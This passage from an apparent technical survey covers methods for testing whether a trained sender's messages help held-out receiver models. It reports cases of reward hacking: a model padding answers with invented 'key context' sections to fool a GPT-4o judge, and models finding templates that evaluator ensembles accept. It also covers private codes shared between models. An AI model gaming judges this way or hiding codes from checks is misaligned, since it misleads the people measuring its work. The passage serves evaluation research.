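| Different family (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer was statistically significant in every row, so none of these shared properties is necessary for transfer. But most of the effect disappeared with the first steps away from an identical model, and it did not decline steadily after that. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required such long training that the students became worse at modeling language in general.

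Other results from the same study explain how students built on a different model from the teacher's can pick up a trait. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that occurred with the same frequencies, Pythia students still showed 40% to 92% of the effect. Part of the signal was therefore in the frequencies, which a student can learn without sharing the teacher's model. In further experiments, students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from finished text. The trait passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and students built on the teacher's own model had no consistent advantage. These pairs had compatible tokenizers, so the study can't show how much a shared tokenizer contributes.

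Subliminal learning is only indirect evidence about messages, because the students train on the text, while a frozen receiver just reads it. It becomes directly relevant if someone fine-tunes a receiver on the sender's messages. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* reviews several studies in which ordinary prose seems to carry traits between model families more easily than numbers do. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a receiver from another family is immune to hidden content in advice or explanations.

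The direction of transfer also matters. The smallest Pythia model's preference transferred to every larger one up to 2.8 billion parameters, but little transferred from any of them to it. A model that sends a signal well may receive it poorly, so evaluators should test related models as receivers.

### When an outsider has learned the code

Models from different makers can also develop a shared code after their release. In *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization*, Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya (2026) used GLM-5 as the sender and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the receiver, without changing either model's weights. The sender described a four-letter string using twelve symbols from a two-symbol alphabet, and the receiver had to pick the right string out of eight. After each round, both models were told only whether the choice was correct. Separate optimizers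 used these results to rewrite the two models' prompts.

With the original prompts, the pair chose correctly 33.3% of the time. With the optimized prompts, they scored 90.6% on strings that had not appeared during optimization. A receiver that didn't know the code but noticed repeated patterns in the messages would be expected to score 58.9%. In a harder game, where chance was 5%, only one of ten runs succeeded fully, scoring 87.8%, and the other nine averaged 14.1%. When Anand and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol instead of Claude Opus 4.8 to rewrite the receiver's prompts, all four runs succeeded.

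Neither optimizer had access to the other's rounds, but the same model wrote both sets of prompts. Its biases may have helped the pair converge on one code, so sharing an optimizer is another way receivers could be related.

In a transfer test, a receiver from a different model family is not held out if someone has adapted it to the sender, whether by changing its weights or prompt or by giving it examples of earlier messages or memory of earlier exchanges. A code in a prompt is at least easy to find. In the successful runs, the optimized prompts stated the rule in plain text, and the pair could communicate without memory of earlier rounds. Evaluators should therefore read everything the receiver gets besides the task and the message, or start it with a fresh prompt.

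### A ladder of receivers

Evaluators can order receivers from most to least closely related to the training receiver. A failure at one point in this order means that the uplift persisted on the more closely related receivers but not on this one.

| Receiver | What changes | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Another seed | The random starting weights and often the order of the data | A private code tied to one set of weights |
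| Another size | The weights and the model's capacity | A code tied to those weights, or a message suited to one level of ability |
| Another version | Newer data and different later training | Tailoring to one version's habits, or a code that later training removed |
| Another family | The data, the teachers and usually the tokenizer | Tailoring or a private code that works throughout the first family |
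| Another kind of reader, such as a person | The reader is not a language model | A weakness or convention that language models have in common |

Before drawing any of these conclusions, the evaluator should check that the new receiver had room to improve and was able to do the task. A smaller model may be too weak to follow good advice, a newer version may refuse the task, and a person may lack background knowledge that every current model has.

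The rungs are unevenly spaced and only approximately ordered. In Tang and colleagues' results, changing the receiver's seed removed nearly as much of the effect as changing its family. The first rung is also hard to test with large models, because developers rarely release two that differ only in seed.

Starting with a receiver from another family is usually most efficient. If uplift stays the same there, testing closer relatives adds little, although even unrelated families make some of the same mistakes. If uplift falls, testing closer relatives can show where the loss begins. In Singhal and colleagues' results, for example, most of the uplift remained when the receiver was a gpt-oss model of a different size, but not when it came from another line of OpenAI models. This suggests that the prompts suited something particular to the gpt-oss models.

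## Deciding how many receivers are enough

Three to five receivers from different families are usually enough, because current models are so similar that more receivers add little. Ten current models may provide only as much evidence as two independent receivers. Adding receivers also can't expose content that works on every current model.

### The effective number of receivers

Suppose an evaluator averages the uplift from one sender's messages over n receivers. Each receiver's result differs somewhat from the general usefulness of the messages because of that receiver's habits and gaps in knowledge. If these deviations are independent, they partly cancel, and each new receiver makes the average more accurate. If the receivers have the same habits, the deviations point in the same direction and remain in the average. The number of independent receivers that would give an equally accurate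 average is

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r is the average correlation between receivers' responses to the message, which is 0 if the responses are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The formula comes from Leslie Kish's 1965 book on survey sampling and follows from the variance of an average. If each deviation has variance s², the average of n deviations has variance s²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n, compared with s²/n if the receivers were independent.

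Six receivers with r = 0.6 count as 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.6) = 1.5 independent receivers, and six with r = 0.2 count as 3. As the number of receivers grows, this effective number approaches 1/r but never exceeds it.

| Receivers | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| No limit | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

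Similar receivers also make the average look more precise than it is. Suppose the deviations have a standard deviation of 8 points and r is 0.6. The true standard error for six receivers is then 8 / √1.5, or 6.5 points. But the shared part of the deviations moves all six results together, so they have a standard deviation of only about 5.1 points around their own average (8 × √0.4). An evaluator who treats the results as independent would report a standard error of 5.1 / √6, or 2.1 points.

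Agreement about real merit should not count towards r, since a good message ought to help every receiver. Studies of models as judges can exclude this agreement because the right verdict is known, so they can correlate only the errors. The formula also assumes all deviations are on the same scale. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that for raw errors it is exact only if every model's errors have the same variance. A weak receiver with much room to improve can have far larger swings in uplift than a strong one, and then dominates the average.

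### How similar current models are

Most measurements of similarity between models come from models that answer questions or judge answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they chose randomly among the wrong options. For 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions both missed, so an evaluator who used both would in effect have one receiver. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

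These percentages are not correlations, so they can't be used as r in the formula. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) calculated r for nine models from seven families. The models judged how two sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other, and a verdict counted as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Any five of them were equivalent to 2.0 on average, and no number of similar models could be equivalent to more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. When the task was to choose the better of two responses, r was 0.44, which makes ten models equivalent to two independent ones.

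Using different families helps, but how much it helps varies widely between studies. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured errors among 21 judge configurations that checked product data, and *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured errors on benchmark questions.

| Study and task | r within families | r between families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, relation between sentences | 0.44 | 0.39 |
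| *SynthAVE*, product data | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Chen, mixed benchmarks | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, one harder benchmark | 0.40 | 0.38 |

At the values in the last column, six receivers from six families would be worth 1.8 to 2.2 independent ones. In Kohli's study, the three most similar pairs of judges all came from different families. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective number to 1.9, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. In contrast, *SynthAVE* found that a judge from a new family added much more than a new prompt for a family already on the panel.

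The correlation between receivers, r, depends on the task at least as much as on the model family. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model, which makes the three worth 1.2 independent forecasters. Claude and Gemini were the most similar pair in Kohli's study, at 0.60, but *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found almost no correlation between them (0.12) over 62 tasks. Another group of models in that study averaged 0.90. So an evaluator can't take r from a study of a different task.

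Adding judges to a panel soon stops helping much. In *RoPoLL* (2026), which used 13 judges with average correlations of 0.49 to 0.71, the gains flattened after three judges. Running one model repeatedly does not replace adding a second model, because the errors of repeated votes correlated at 0.66 to 0.97 in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026). Repeated runs make the result for one receiver more precise, but they don't remove that receiver's biases from the average.

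### Whether similarity rises with capability

Most of the evidence indicates that more capable models make more similar mistakes. The difficulty in measuring this is that accurate models agree often simply because they are both right. Two independent models that each answer 90% of questions correctly agree on at least 81% of them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with the formula

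similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option, and chance agreement is the probability that independent models of the same accuracy would do so. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose clearly with accuracy. Harder questions explained little of this rise. The rise was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. The study covers only multiple-choice questions, where few different mistakes are possible.

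Kim and colleagues found the same trend, but whether accuracy or a shared maker had the larger effect depended on the leaderboard. On the first, a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with 5.5 points more agreement on wrong answers, and having the same maker with 2.2 points more. On the second, the figures were 1.4 and 6.6 points.

Two models can also appear similar because both fail on hard questions. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, removed this effect in a study of 18 models from six families. Their method has four steps:

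1. Estimate how hard each question is from the share of the other models that miss it.
2. Estimate each model's probability of failing a question of that difficulty.
3. Multiply the probabilities for two models to get the rate at which they would fail together if they were independent.
4. Subtract this from the actual joint failures and average the differences, with more weight on easy questions, where failing together is more surprising.

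Kuai and colleagues call the excess "behavioral entanglement". It was strong within families such as Llama, but it also appeared among GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which come from three makers. They suggest that overlapping training signals and alignment methods may cause it, but the cause can't be identified from their study.

Newer work mostly agrees. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), more capable pairs of models acted more alike even after correcting for shared makers, though the study had only 21 pairs. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had models count specific items in texts, and the counts of two 2026 models correlated at 0.75, compared with 0.43 for their predecessors. In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, however, the two high-fidelity models, Claude and Gemini, were nearly uncorrelated.

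A panel of only the strongest models may therefore be less varied than its list of makers suggests. Including a mid-sized receiver could reduce r, as long as it can do the task.

### Task errors and responses to a message

All these studies measure errors in the models' own answers, verdicts or decisions. A transfer test concerns whether receivers respond to a message in the same way, and correlated task errors are only a stand-in for that. Two receivers can miss the same question for different reasons, so an explanation may help one and not the other. *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) likewise defines the usefulness of a passage separately for each model.

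Receivers' responses to messages could be much less correlated than their task errors. In Yang and Fan's measurements, the uplifts from web-development skills were nearly uncorrelated between models, which would make their four models equivalent to almost four independent receivers. But noise also lowers a measured correlation, so the receivers may be less independent than they look. If half the variance in each receiver's measured uplift is noise, a true correlation of 0.6 appears as 0.3.

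Kuai and colleagues provide some evidence that task errors are informative. They measured entanglement on one set of questions, then had three of the models judge other models' answers to different questions. A judge is closer to a receiver than a model working alone is, because it reads another model's answer. The more entangled a judge was with the model it judged, the more it tended to accept that model's wrong answers. The rank correlation was 0.51 on questions from the same benchmark and 0.44 on mathematics problems. Plain correlation between the models' results, which doesn't adjust for difficulty, predicted almost nothing (0.06). Even the adjusted measure left most of the variation unexplained.

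An evaluator can measure r directly by giving every receiver the same set of messages known to have no merit. Any uplift from these messages is an error, so the correlation between receivers' uplifts across the set is a correlation between their errors. Each receiver needs several runs per message to reduce the noise. The set also needs to be fairly large, since Kohli's effective number became stable only at about 200 items.

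### When two receivers are enough

Few receivers can suffice when nobody has optimized the messages against them. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, scored 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 open models by how well weaker models could finish from part of a trace. The traces covered competition mathematics, graduate-level science and the logic puzzles of a law school admission test. They call the score transfer utility and calculate it as follows:

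1. Take a trace that led to a correct answer and divide it into sentences.
2. Give a weaker model the problem and the first three sentences, and let it continue to an answer.
3. Repeat this with the first six sentences, the first nine and so on, up to the full trace.
4. Average the weaker model's accuracy over evenly spaced points along the trace.

If the weaker model fails until it has seen 60% of a trace and succeeds from then on, the trace scores about 0.4. A trace scores higher if its early parts help. The measure doesn't subtract the weaker model's score without a trace, so it isn't strictly uplift.

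Roytburg and colleagues ranked the 12 writers with two receivers, Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. The two rankings correlated at 0.80 for mathematics, 0.96 for science and 0.93 for logic, an average of about 0.90. Much stronger receivers gave similar rankings. On one set of mathematics problems, Llama-3.3-70B alone solved 53 percentage points more of the problems than the two small models did on average, but its ranking of the writers still correlated at 0.92 with Phi-3-Mini's. A Qwen receiver ranked writers built on Qwen models an average of two places higher in mathematics, so a shared origin had some effect.

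With only 12 writers, these correlations are uncertain, and the 95% interval for mathematics runs from 0.41 to 0.92. Agreement between receivers also doesn't prove that a trace explains anything. When Roytburg and colleagues left out partial traces that already contained the answer, the top writer in mathematics, Kimi-K2-Thinking, fell to sixth.

The correlation of 0.90 compares writers by their averages over many traces, so a receiver's odd responses to single traces largely cancel. It also includes agreement about real differences between the writers. For both reasons, it is not the same as the r in the formula. A correlation this high means that a second receiver would rarely change the order of these writers, so one or two receivers are enough to rank them.

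That need not hold after optimization. Nobody had trained the 12 writers to help Phi-3-Mini or Llama, and Roytburg and colleagues describe the differences in legibility largely as by-products of training for other goals. Suppose a message's score on one receiver is q + a, where q is quality that helps every receiver and a is whatever suits only this one. If someone selects messages for a high score, and q and a are independent and normally distributed, the expected share of the gain that carries over to other receivers is

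share carried over = variance of q / (variance of q + variance of a)

When q has a variance of 9 and a has a variance of 1, 90% of the gain carries over. But reinforcement learning changes the writer rather than only selecting from existing messages, so the writer can produce messages that exploit quirks that ordinary messages don't trigger. If training raises the variance of a to 9, only 50% of the gain carries over, and a correlation measured on ordinary messages would not reveal this. In a real case, the prompt writer trained by Singhal and colleagues lost most of its uplift outside the gpt-oss models. An evaluator who relies on a few receivers should therefore check again how well they agree, using messages from the trained sender.

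### A floor that more receivers can't lower

The effective number describes the accuracy of an average. To catch gaming, an evaluator also needs to know how often content without merit fools every receiver in the test. Suppose that a share p of gaming content exploits a weakness common to all receivers, and that the rest fools each receiver independently with probability a. With m receivers,

share that fools all receivers = p + (1 − p)aᵐ

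If gaming content has a chance a = 0.3 of fooling each receiver, and the receivers share no weakness, it fools all four 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.8% of the time. If 10% of it exploits a weakness that all four share, that rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0081, or about 10.7%.

| Receivers | No common weakness | Common weakness in 10% of content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 37% |
| 2 | 9% | 18.1% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 10.7% |
| 6 | 0.07% | 10.1% |
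| 10 | 0.0006% | 10.0% |

The first few receivers remove most of the content that can be caught this way. After that, the figure stays just above 10% however many receivers the evaluator adds.

A low correlation between receivers doesn't rule out such a floor. In the example with a common weakness, the correlation between any two receivers is only 0.19, so six of them would count as about three independent ones. Yet one gaming message in ten still fools every receiver on the panel.

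Chen uses the same formula for questions that every model gets wrong, and proves that correlations between pairs can't determine how often this happens. Suppose each of three receivers falls for half of a set of messages, and no two receivers' results are correlated. If the receivers are fully independent, one message in eight fools all three. With the same correlations, that share could instead be one in four, if every message fools either exactly one receiver or all three, or zero, if every message fools either none or exactly two.

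Chen's measurements suggest that real models have such a floor. In a test of 67 models from 21 providers, all of them failed the same 5.2% of 330 mathematics problems. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2.1%. The prediction was accurate for two models and got worse as Chen added more. The 5.2% rests on only 17 problems, so its 95% interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. Some of these problems may be too hard for current models, so the figure is not an estimate of how much gaming content would fool them all.

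A task's format can hide a failure that all the receivers share. Chen gave models the same 79 science questions in two formats. With multiple-choice options, at least one model answered each question correctly. When the models had to write their own answers, every model failed the same 10 questions. A lucky guess by one receiver can make a weakness look less widespread than it is, so tasks with open answers are better for finding shared failures.

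Testers have to estimate the floor directly, by measuring what share of messages without merit fool every receiver. If the true share were 10%, a random sample of 30 such messages would have only a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of including none that fool every receiver. Finding none in 30 is therefore fairly good evidence that the floor is below 10%, but showing that it is below 1% requires finding none in about 300. The result applies only to the kinds of gaming in the sample, and a trained sender may find others. Once a test has four or five receivers, the budget for another is usually better spent on more of these messages or on human readers, who may not have the same weakness.

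## Keeping test receivers out of training and using ensembles

Evaluators should decide how each receiver will be used before training starts, and run the held-out ones only once, at the end. Training on several receivers can produce messages that help all of them, but the evidence is mixed on whether it helps receivers that weren't used in training.

### Three roles for receivers

| Role | Use | When it runs |
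|---|---|---|
| Training receiver | Gives the sender its reward | Throughout training |
| Selection receiver | Helps developers choose among saved versions (checkpoints), prompts and settings | As often as they need |
| Held-out receiver | Measures transfer | Once, after the developers have fixed everything else |

Selection receivers are easy to overlook because they give no reward. Suppose developers save 20 versions of a sender and keep the one whose messages help GPT-5.2 most. That sender will be partly fitted to GPT-5.2, even though no training step used GPT-5.2, so measuring its uplift on that model is no longer a fair test.

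Researchers routinely divide tasks in the same way. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026) use half of their workplace tasks to improve skills, a quarter to choose among versions and a quarter for the final test. A transfer test needs to divide both tasks and receivers, so that the final test combines new tasks with new receivers.

Each role should also have its own model families, because selection with one model can bias the results of its relatives. For *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, researchers chose test items with the help of models from five makers. They then rescored each maker's models on items chosen without its own model. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, scores rose by 0.12 for Meta's models and by 0.07 for DeepSeek's and xAI's. The effect persisted when the researchers left out the scores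 of the model that had helped choose the items. Google's and OpenAI's scores hardly changed, so the bias does not affect every family. Selection made the relatives look worse in this case, but choosing a sender because it helps one receiver would tend to make that receiver's relatives look better.

### How repeated looks use up a held-out receiver

Picking the best of several versions by their test scores inflates the result. For example, when Singhal and colleagues tested ten prompts on gemma-4-26b, the best prompt gave a gain of 2.8 points, although the average was a loss.

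The size of the effect depends on how many versions the evaluator compares. Suppose all versions are equally useful, but a receiver's score for each one deviates from its true usefulness, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The version with the highest score then looks better than it is. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove an upper bound on this overstatement. For the best of K versions, with errors that are normally distributed around zero with variance v, it is

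expected overstatement ≤ √(2v ln K)

| Versions compared | Expected overstatement in points, if errors are independent | Upper bound in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 6.4 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 9.1 |

Comparing ten versions causes more than half as much overstatement as comparing a hundred. Running more tasks only partly reduces it, because the receiver's tendencies affect results on the new tasks too.

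Selection can also happen informally, when developers look at a result, change the training and look again. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) gives an example with tasks instead of receivers. Developers tuned a judge's prompt on 15 code directories and reached 80% agreement with human labels. On the full set of 54 repositories, the same prompt agreed with the labels only 51.9% of the time.

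Cynthia Dwork and colleagues developed a theory of this problem in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They consider an analyst who chooses each new analysis after seeing earlier results. If she can consult the held-out data freely, she gradually fits her conclusions to it. They propose a "reusable holdout", which she can access only through an algorithm that limits what she learns. In one version, the algorithm checks whether her results hold up on the held-out data. The guarantee holds because the whole exchange can be described briefly, so it can't give her much detail to fit. For instance, ten yes-or-no answers have only 1,024 possible combinations, while ten exact scores have far more.

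*The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that the number of bad hypotheses this method can handle grows only with the square of the size of the holdout set. That limit is high with thousands of data points but low with the three or four held-out receivers an evaluator may have. Testing on more tasks doesn't add receivers, and the theory assumes independent data points, which related models are not. The method is therefore a poor substitute for fresh receivers.

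The evaluator should write down the criterion for passing before running the held-out receivers. If the sender fails and the developers retrain it in response, those receivers become selection receivers, and the next test needs new ones. Newly released models can serve if their origin is different enough. When none are available, a third party can run the test and return only "pass" or "fail", which slows the leak of information but doesn't stop it. The evaluator should also report how many times anyone looked at the held-out results.

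### New questions with the same judge

Holding out tasks is not enough if the same model scores both the training and test answers. In *When the Judge Gets Played*, Su (2026) describes an accidental example. One run in a comparison of 16 trained Qwen3-4B to answer questions from the HotpotQA dataset, using GPT-4o's judgments as the reward. Su also tested the model on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions not used in training, but GPT-4o judged those answers too.

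After about 400 training steps, judged accuracy on SimpleQA jumped from about 5% to about 95%. In a fixed sample of 150 questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the answers correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer, compared with 8.0% before training. The model had learned to write longer answers with headings, bullet points and invented "key context" sections. When Su had GPT-4o add such formatting to answers from other runs and from the untrained model, without changing their content, judged accuracy rose by 7 to 13 points.

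Judging the same answers five times gave nearly the same accuracy each time, so repetition would not have exposed the problem. Searching for the reference answer exposed it, although this crude check can miss correct answers that are worded differently. The exploit appeared in only one of the 16 runs, and Su hasn't seen it again since switching to a shorter judging prompt. It still shows that a gain on new questions can come entirely from the judge. The same could happen with a receiver, because a private code that it can decode could still work on new tasks.

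### Rotating the held-out family

If only one family is held out, its peculiarities may make the test result unusual. Leave-one-family-out testing addresses this by repeating the training with a different family held out each time. With four families, each of four runs could use two for training, one for selection and one for the test, with every family serving as the test family once.

*LLMTrace* (2025) tested a detector of AI-written text by leaving all of one provider's models out of training in each run, because other versions of the test model could have revealed its style. The detector's score fell by less than 1.5 points for the three families tested, Mistral, DeepSeek and Llama. However, the DeepSeek test model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and leaving out DeepSeek's other models does not exclude that model's Qwen relatives.

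The rotation requires one training run per family. Asawa and colleagues estimated that a single run would take 32,000 calls to the receiver. Four runs would take 128,000 calls if each message goes to one of the two training receivers, or 256,000 if it goes to both, not counting calls for selection and testing. Each run also produces a different sender, so the rotation estimates how well the training method transfers. If a final sender is trained on all four families, none of them is left for a held-out test of that sender.

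Leaving out a single family takes less compute. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) trained a model to propose improvements to other language models and excluded all records of Qwen3 models from its training. The model's proposals for Qwen3 still produced 2.5 times the average gain of the best baseline, GPT-6 Sol with examples. This is good evidence of transfer to Qwen3, but another family might have given a different result.

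### Three ways to combine training receivers

Developers can combine the uplifts of several training receivers by averaging them, by taking the lowest, or by sampling one receiver at a time. Suppose two messages have these uplifts in points:

| Message | Receiver 1 | Receiver 2 | Receiver 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +20 | +1 | −3 | +6 | −3 |
| B | +6 | +5 | +4 | +5 | +4 |

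*Averaging* favors message A, although most of that message's benefit goes to one receiver. Averaging uses all the measurements, so it is the least noisy of the three methods, but a large gain on one receiver can hide harm to another. Receivers whose scores vary widely can also dominate the training. Seeth and colleagues had a similar problem when optimizing one image for two models, so they rescaled each model's influence to the same size at every step.

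*Taking the lowest uplift* favors message B, so the sender can't earn a high reward by suiting only one receiver. But the lowest of several noisy measurements tends to be too low. If three receivers have the same true uplift and each measurement has a standard error of 3 points, the lowest will be about 2.5 points below the truth on average. A receiver that has no room to improve, or can't do the task, will also often determine the reward whatever the sender writes.

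*Sampling one receiver at a time* gives the same expected reward as averaging. With three receivers, it needs a third of the calls per message, but the reward is noisier. Message A's reward, for example, is +20 or −3 depending on which receiver is sampled. Many training methods compare several messages for the same task, and these should all go to the same receiver. Otherwise a message can score higher just because its receiver is more capable.

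Developers can also replace the receivers during training. In Kaszyński (2026), *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties*, small networks learned to describe the physical properties of objects. Each sender trained with three receivers that all restarted from scratch every 40 rounds, so the sender's code had to stay easy to learn. In 54% of runs, the parts of the message came to stand for separate properties, compared with 20% without the restarts. Frozen language models don't relearn a code in this way, but developers can bring in different ones during training, each of which becomes a training receiver.

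### Reward-model ensembles

The idea of combining several models to prevent gaming is older than training on uplift. A reward model learns from human preferences to score outputs, and developers train a language model to earn high scores. In 2022, Bai and colleagues used one reward model for training and another to measure the result, an early form of held-out test. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that both reward models were pretrained on the same data, so the test may have understated the gaming.

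Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five models from different random seeds and fine-tuned each of them five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. When one of these chose the best of several outputs, reward models with the same pretraining overrated its choices more than those with different pretraining did. The researchers then combined five reward models at a time. In one summarization test, a separate evaluator preferred the chosen summary to one from the starting model in these shares of cases:

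| Reward used to choose the summary | Share preferred |
|---|---|
| A single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining | 90.0% |

Averaging was usually the best or nearly the best way to combine the scores, and taking the minimum was generally worse, though the differences were small.

The ensembles reduced gaming but did not end it. In training for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became shorter and less specific when it was for factual accuracy. Every reward model in the ensemble scored these changes favorably. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the outputs so far from the reward models' training data that they all make the same errors. Using PaLM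 2, which was not trained on the preference data, as the evaluator revealed more gaming than using one that was.

Later theoretical work explains why adding members helps only up to a point. Afrin and Shihab show that averaging removes the members' individual errors but not their shared ones, which is also why the effective number of receivers has a ceiling. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a related result for training. With unbiased rewards, the trained model approaches the best possible one as the number of members, n, grows, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the members share a bias, the trained model approaches the one that is best under the biased average. Disagreement among the members can't reveal this bias, because the bias affects all their scores equally.

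Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, found that even an ensemble of evaluators from different families did not prevent gaming. They trained a Qwen model on school mathematics and rewarded it when evaluators judged its answers correct. With four evaluators, from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, the reward was smoother than with one. After long training, though, accuracy still fell while the reward kept rising, because the model found templates that most of the evaluators accepted. In runs with a single evaluator, showing the evaluator the true answer in 1% of cases prevented most of the decline.

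Uplift improves on these rewards because the receiver must produce an answer that a grader can check against the correct one. A message that merely sounds convincing therefore gets no reward. Private codes and leaked answers can still be rewarded, since they lead the receiver to correct answers.

### One image for two models

Seeth and colleagues directly tested whether training on an ensemble helps receivers outside it. They started with a gray image and repeatedly adjusted its pixels so that a frozen model, shown the image with each task, became more likely to answer correctly. Every 100 steps they scored the image on separate validation tasks, and they kept the best version. They optimized one image on Qwen3.5-4B alone and another on both Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B, which come from different families, giving the two models equal weight. They then tested both images, unchanged, on all four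 of their models. For comparison, GPT-6 Luna wrote text skills by studying Qwen3.5-4B's attempts and keeping only edits that raised Qwen3.5-4B's validation score.

The benchmarks cover quiz questions, tool use, research-level mathematics and travel planning. These are the changes in score, in points, compared with no skill:

| Skill | On Qwen3.5-4B | On Gemma-4-E4B | On Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron-3 |
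|---|---|---|---|
| Image for Qwen3.5-4B | −0.2 to +25.8 | −2.0 to +1.7 | −2.1 to +2.8 |
| Image for Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B | More than +6.5 on every benchmark, up to +31.3 | +11.7 to +35.1 on all but tool use | No better transfer than the single-model image |
| Text skill for Qwen3.5-4B | −2.5 to +6.7 | Gain on quiz questions only | Gain on quiz questions only |

The jointly optimized image helped Gemma a great deal, while the image optimized for Qwen3.5-4B alone did not help it. The joint image also helped Qwen3.5-4B more than the single-model image did. But neither image helped the held-out models, and the single-model image changed their scores about as little as random noise had. Even the larger Qwen model did not benefit. Both Qwen models take images of the same size, so resizing can't explain why the single-model image failed on the larger one.

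The models' descriptions of the joint images fit this pattern. Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma described the images as noise or corrupted in 1% and 3% of answers, compared with 77% for Qwen3.5-9B and 32% for Nemotron-3. The image seems to contain a private code for two models instead of one. Text skills transferred slightly better, raising the quiz scores of all three other models by 1.9 to 5.9 points, but they produced no significant gain on the other benchmarks.

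Images are an extreme case, because an optimizer can adjust every pixel and nothing ties the result to human language. Two models are also a very small ensemble, and Seeth and colleagues suggest that images optimized on a larger, more varied one might also work on other models. For text, Belikova and colleagues report a more encouraging result. Skills based on several models' work records reached 73.1% accuracy across models, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% for skills based on one model's records. But every model tested had contributed records, so none was a held-out receiver.

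### Several student types on one model

Developers can also vary what the receiver needs without changing its underlying model. In *SHERPA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen3-8B teacher helps a Qwen3-1.7B student with a mathematics problem for up to ten turns. The student then attempts the problem eight times, and the teacher's reward is the student's improvement over its unaided accuracy.

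There are seven student types. One has no preference, and the other six each want a particular kind of help, such as a plan with subgoals or a comparison of two approaches. A separate model acts as a gate. If the teacher's message doesn't suit the student's type, the student never sees it, and the teacher gets a scripted complaint instead. The gate also blocks messages that reveal the final answer. Xu and colleagues trained the main teacher on four types and kept three for testing. The student's accuracy after teaching was:

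| Teacher's training | Four training types | Three unseen types | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 47.9% | 48.6% |
| Only the type without a preference | 54.8% | 48.3% | 52.0% |
| Only the type that wants subgoals | 74.5% | 59.9% | 68.2% |
| All four training types | 72.0% | 65.1% | 69.0% |

The difference between 69.0% and 52.0% overstates the value of variety, because training only on the subgoal type gave 68.2%. Variety mattered more for the unseen types, where it added 5.2 points, about twice the standard deviation of 2.6 points across three training runs. In one case, the subgoal teacher did worse than the untrained one. Students who wanted to watch a single step scored 40.8% with the subgoal teacher, 47.8% with the untrained teacher and 51.8% with the teacher trained on four types.

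Xu and colleagues then replaced the student with models from other families, which makes this a test on held-out receivers.

| Student model | Untrained teacher | Trained on the type without a preference | Trained on four types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (training receiver) | 48.6% | 52.0% | 69.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 14.3% | 13.1% | 21.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.5% | 33.1% | 53.5% |

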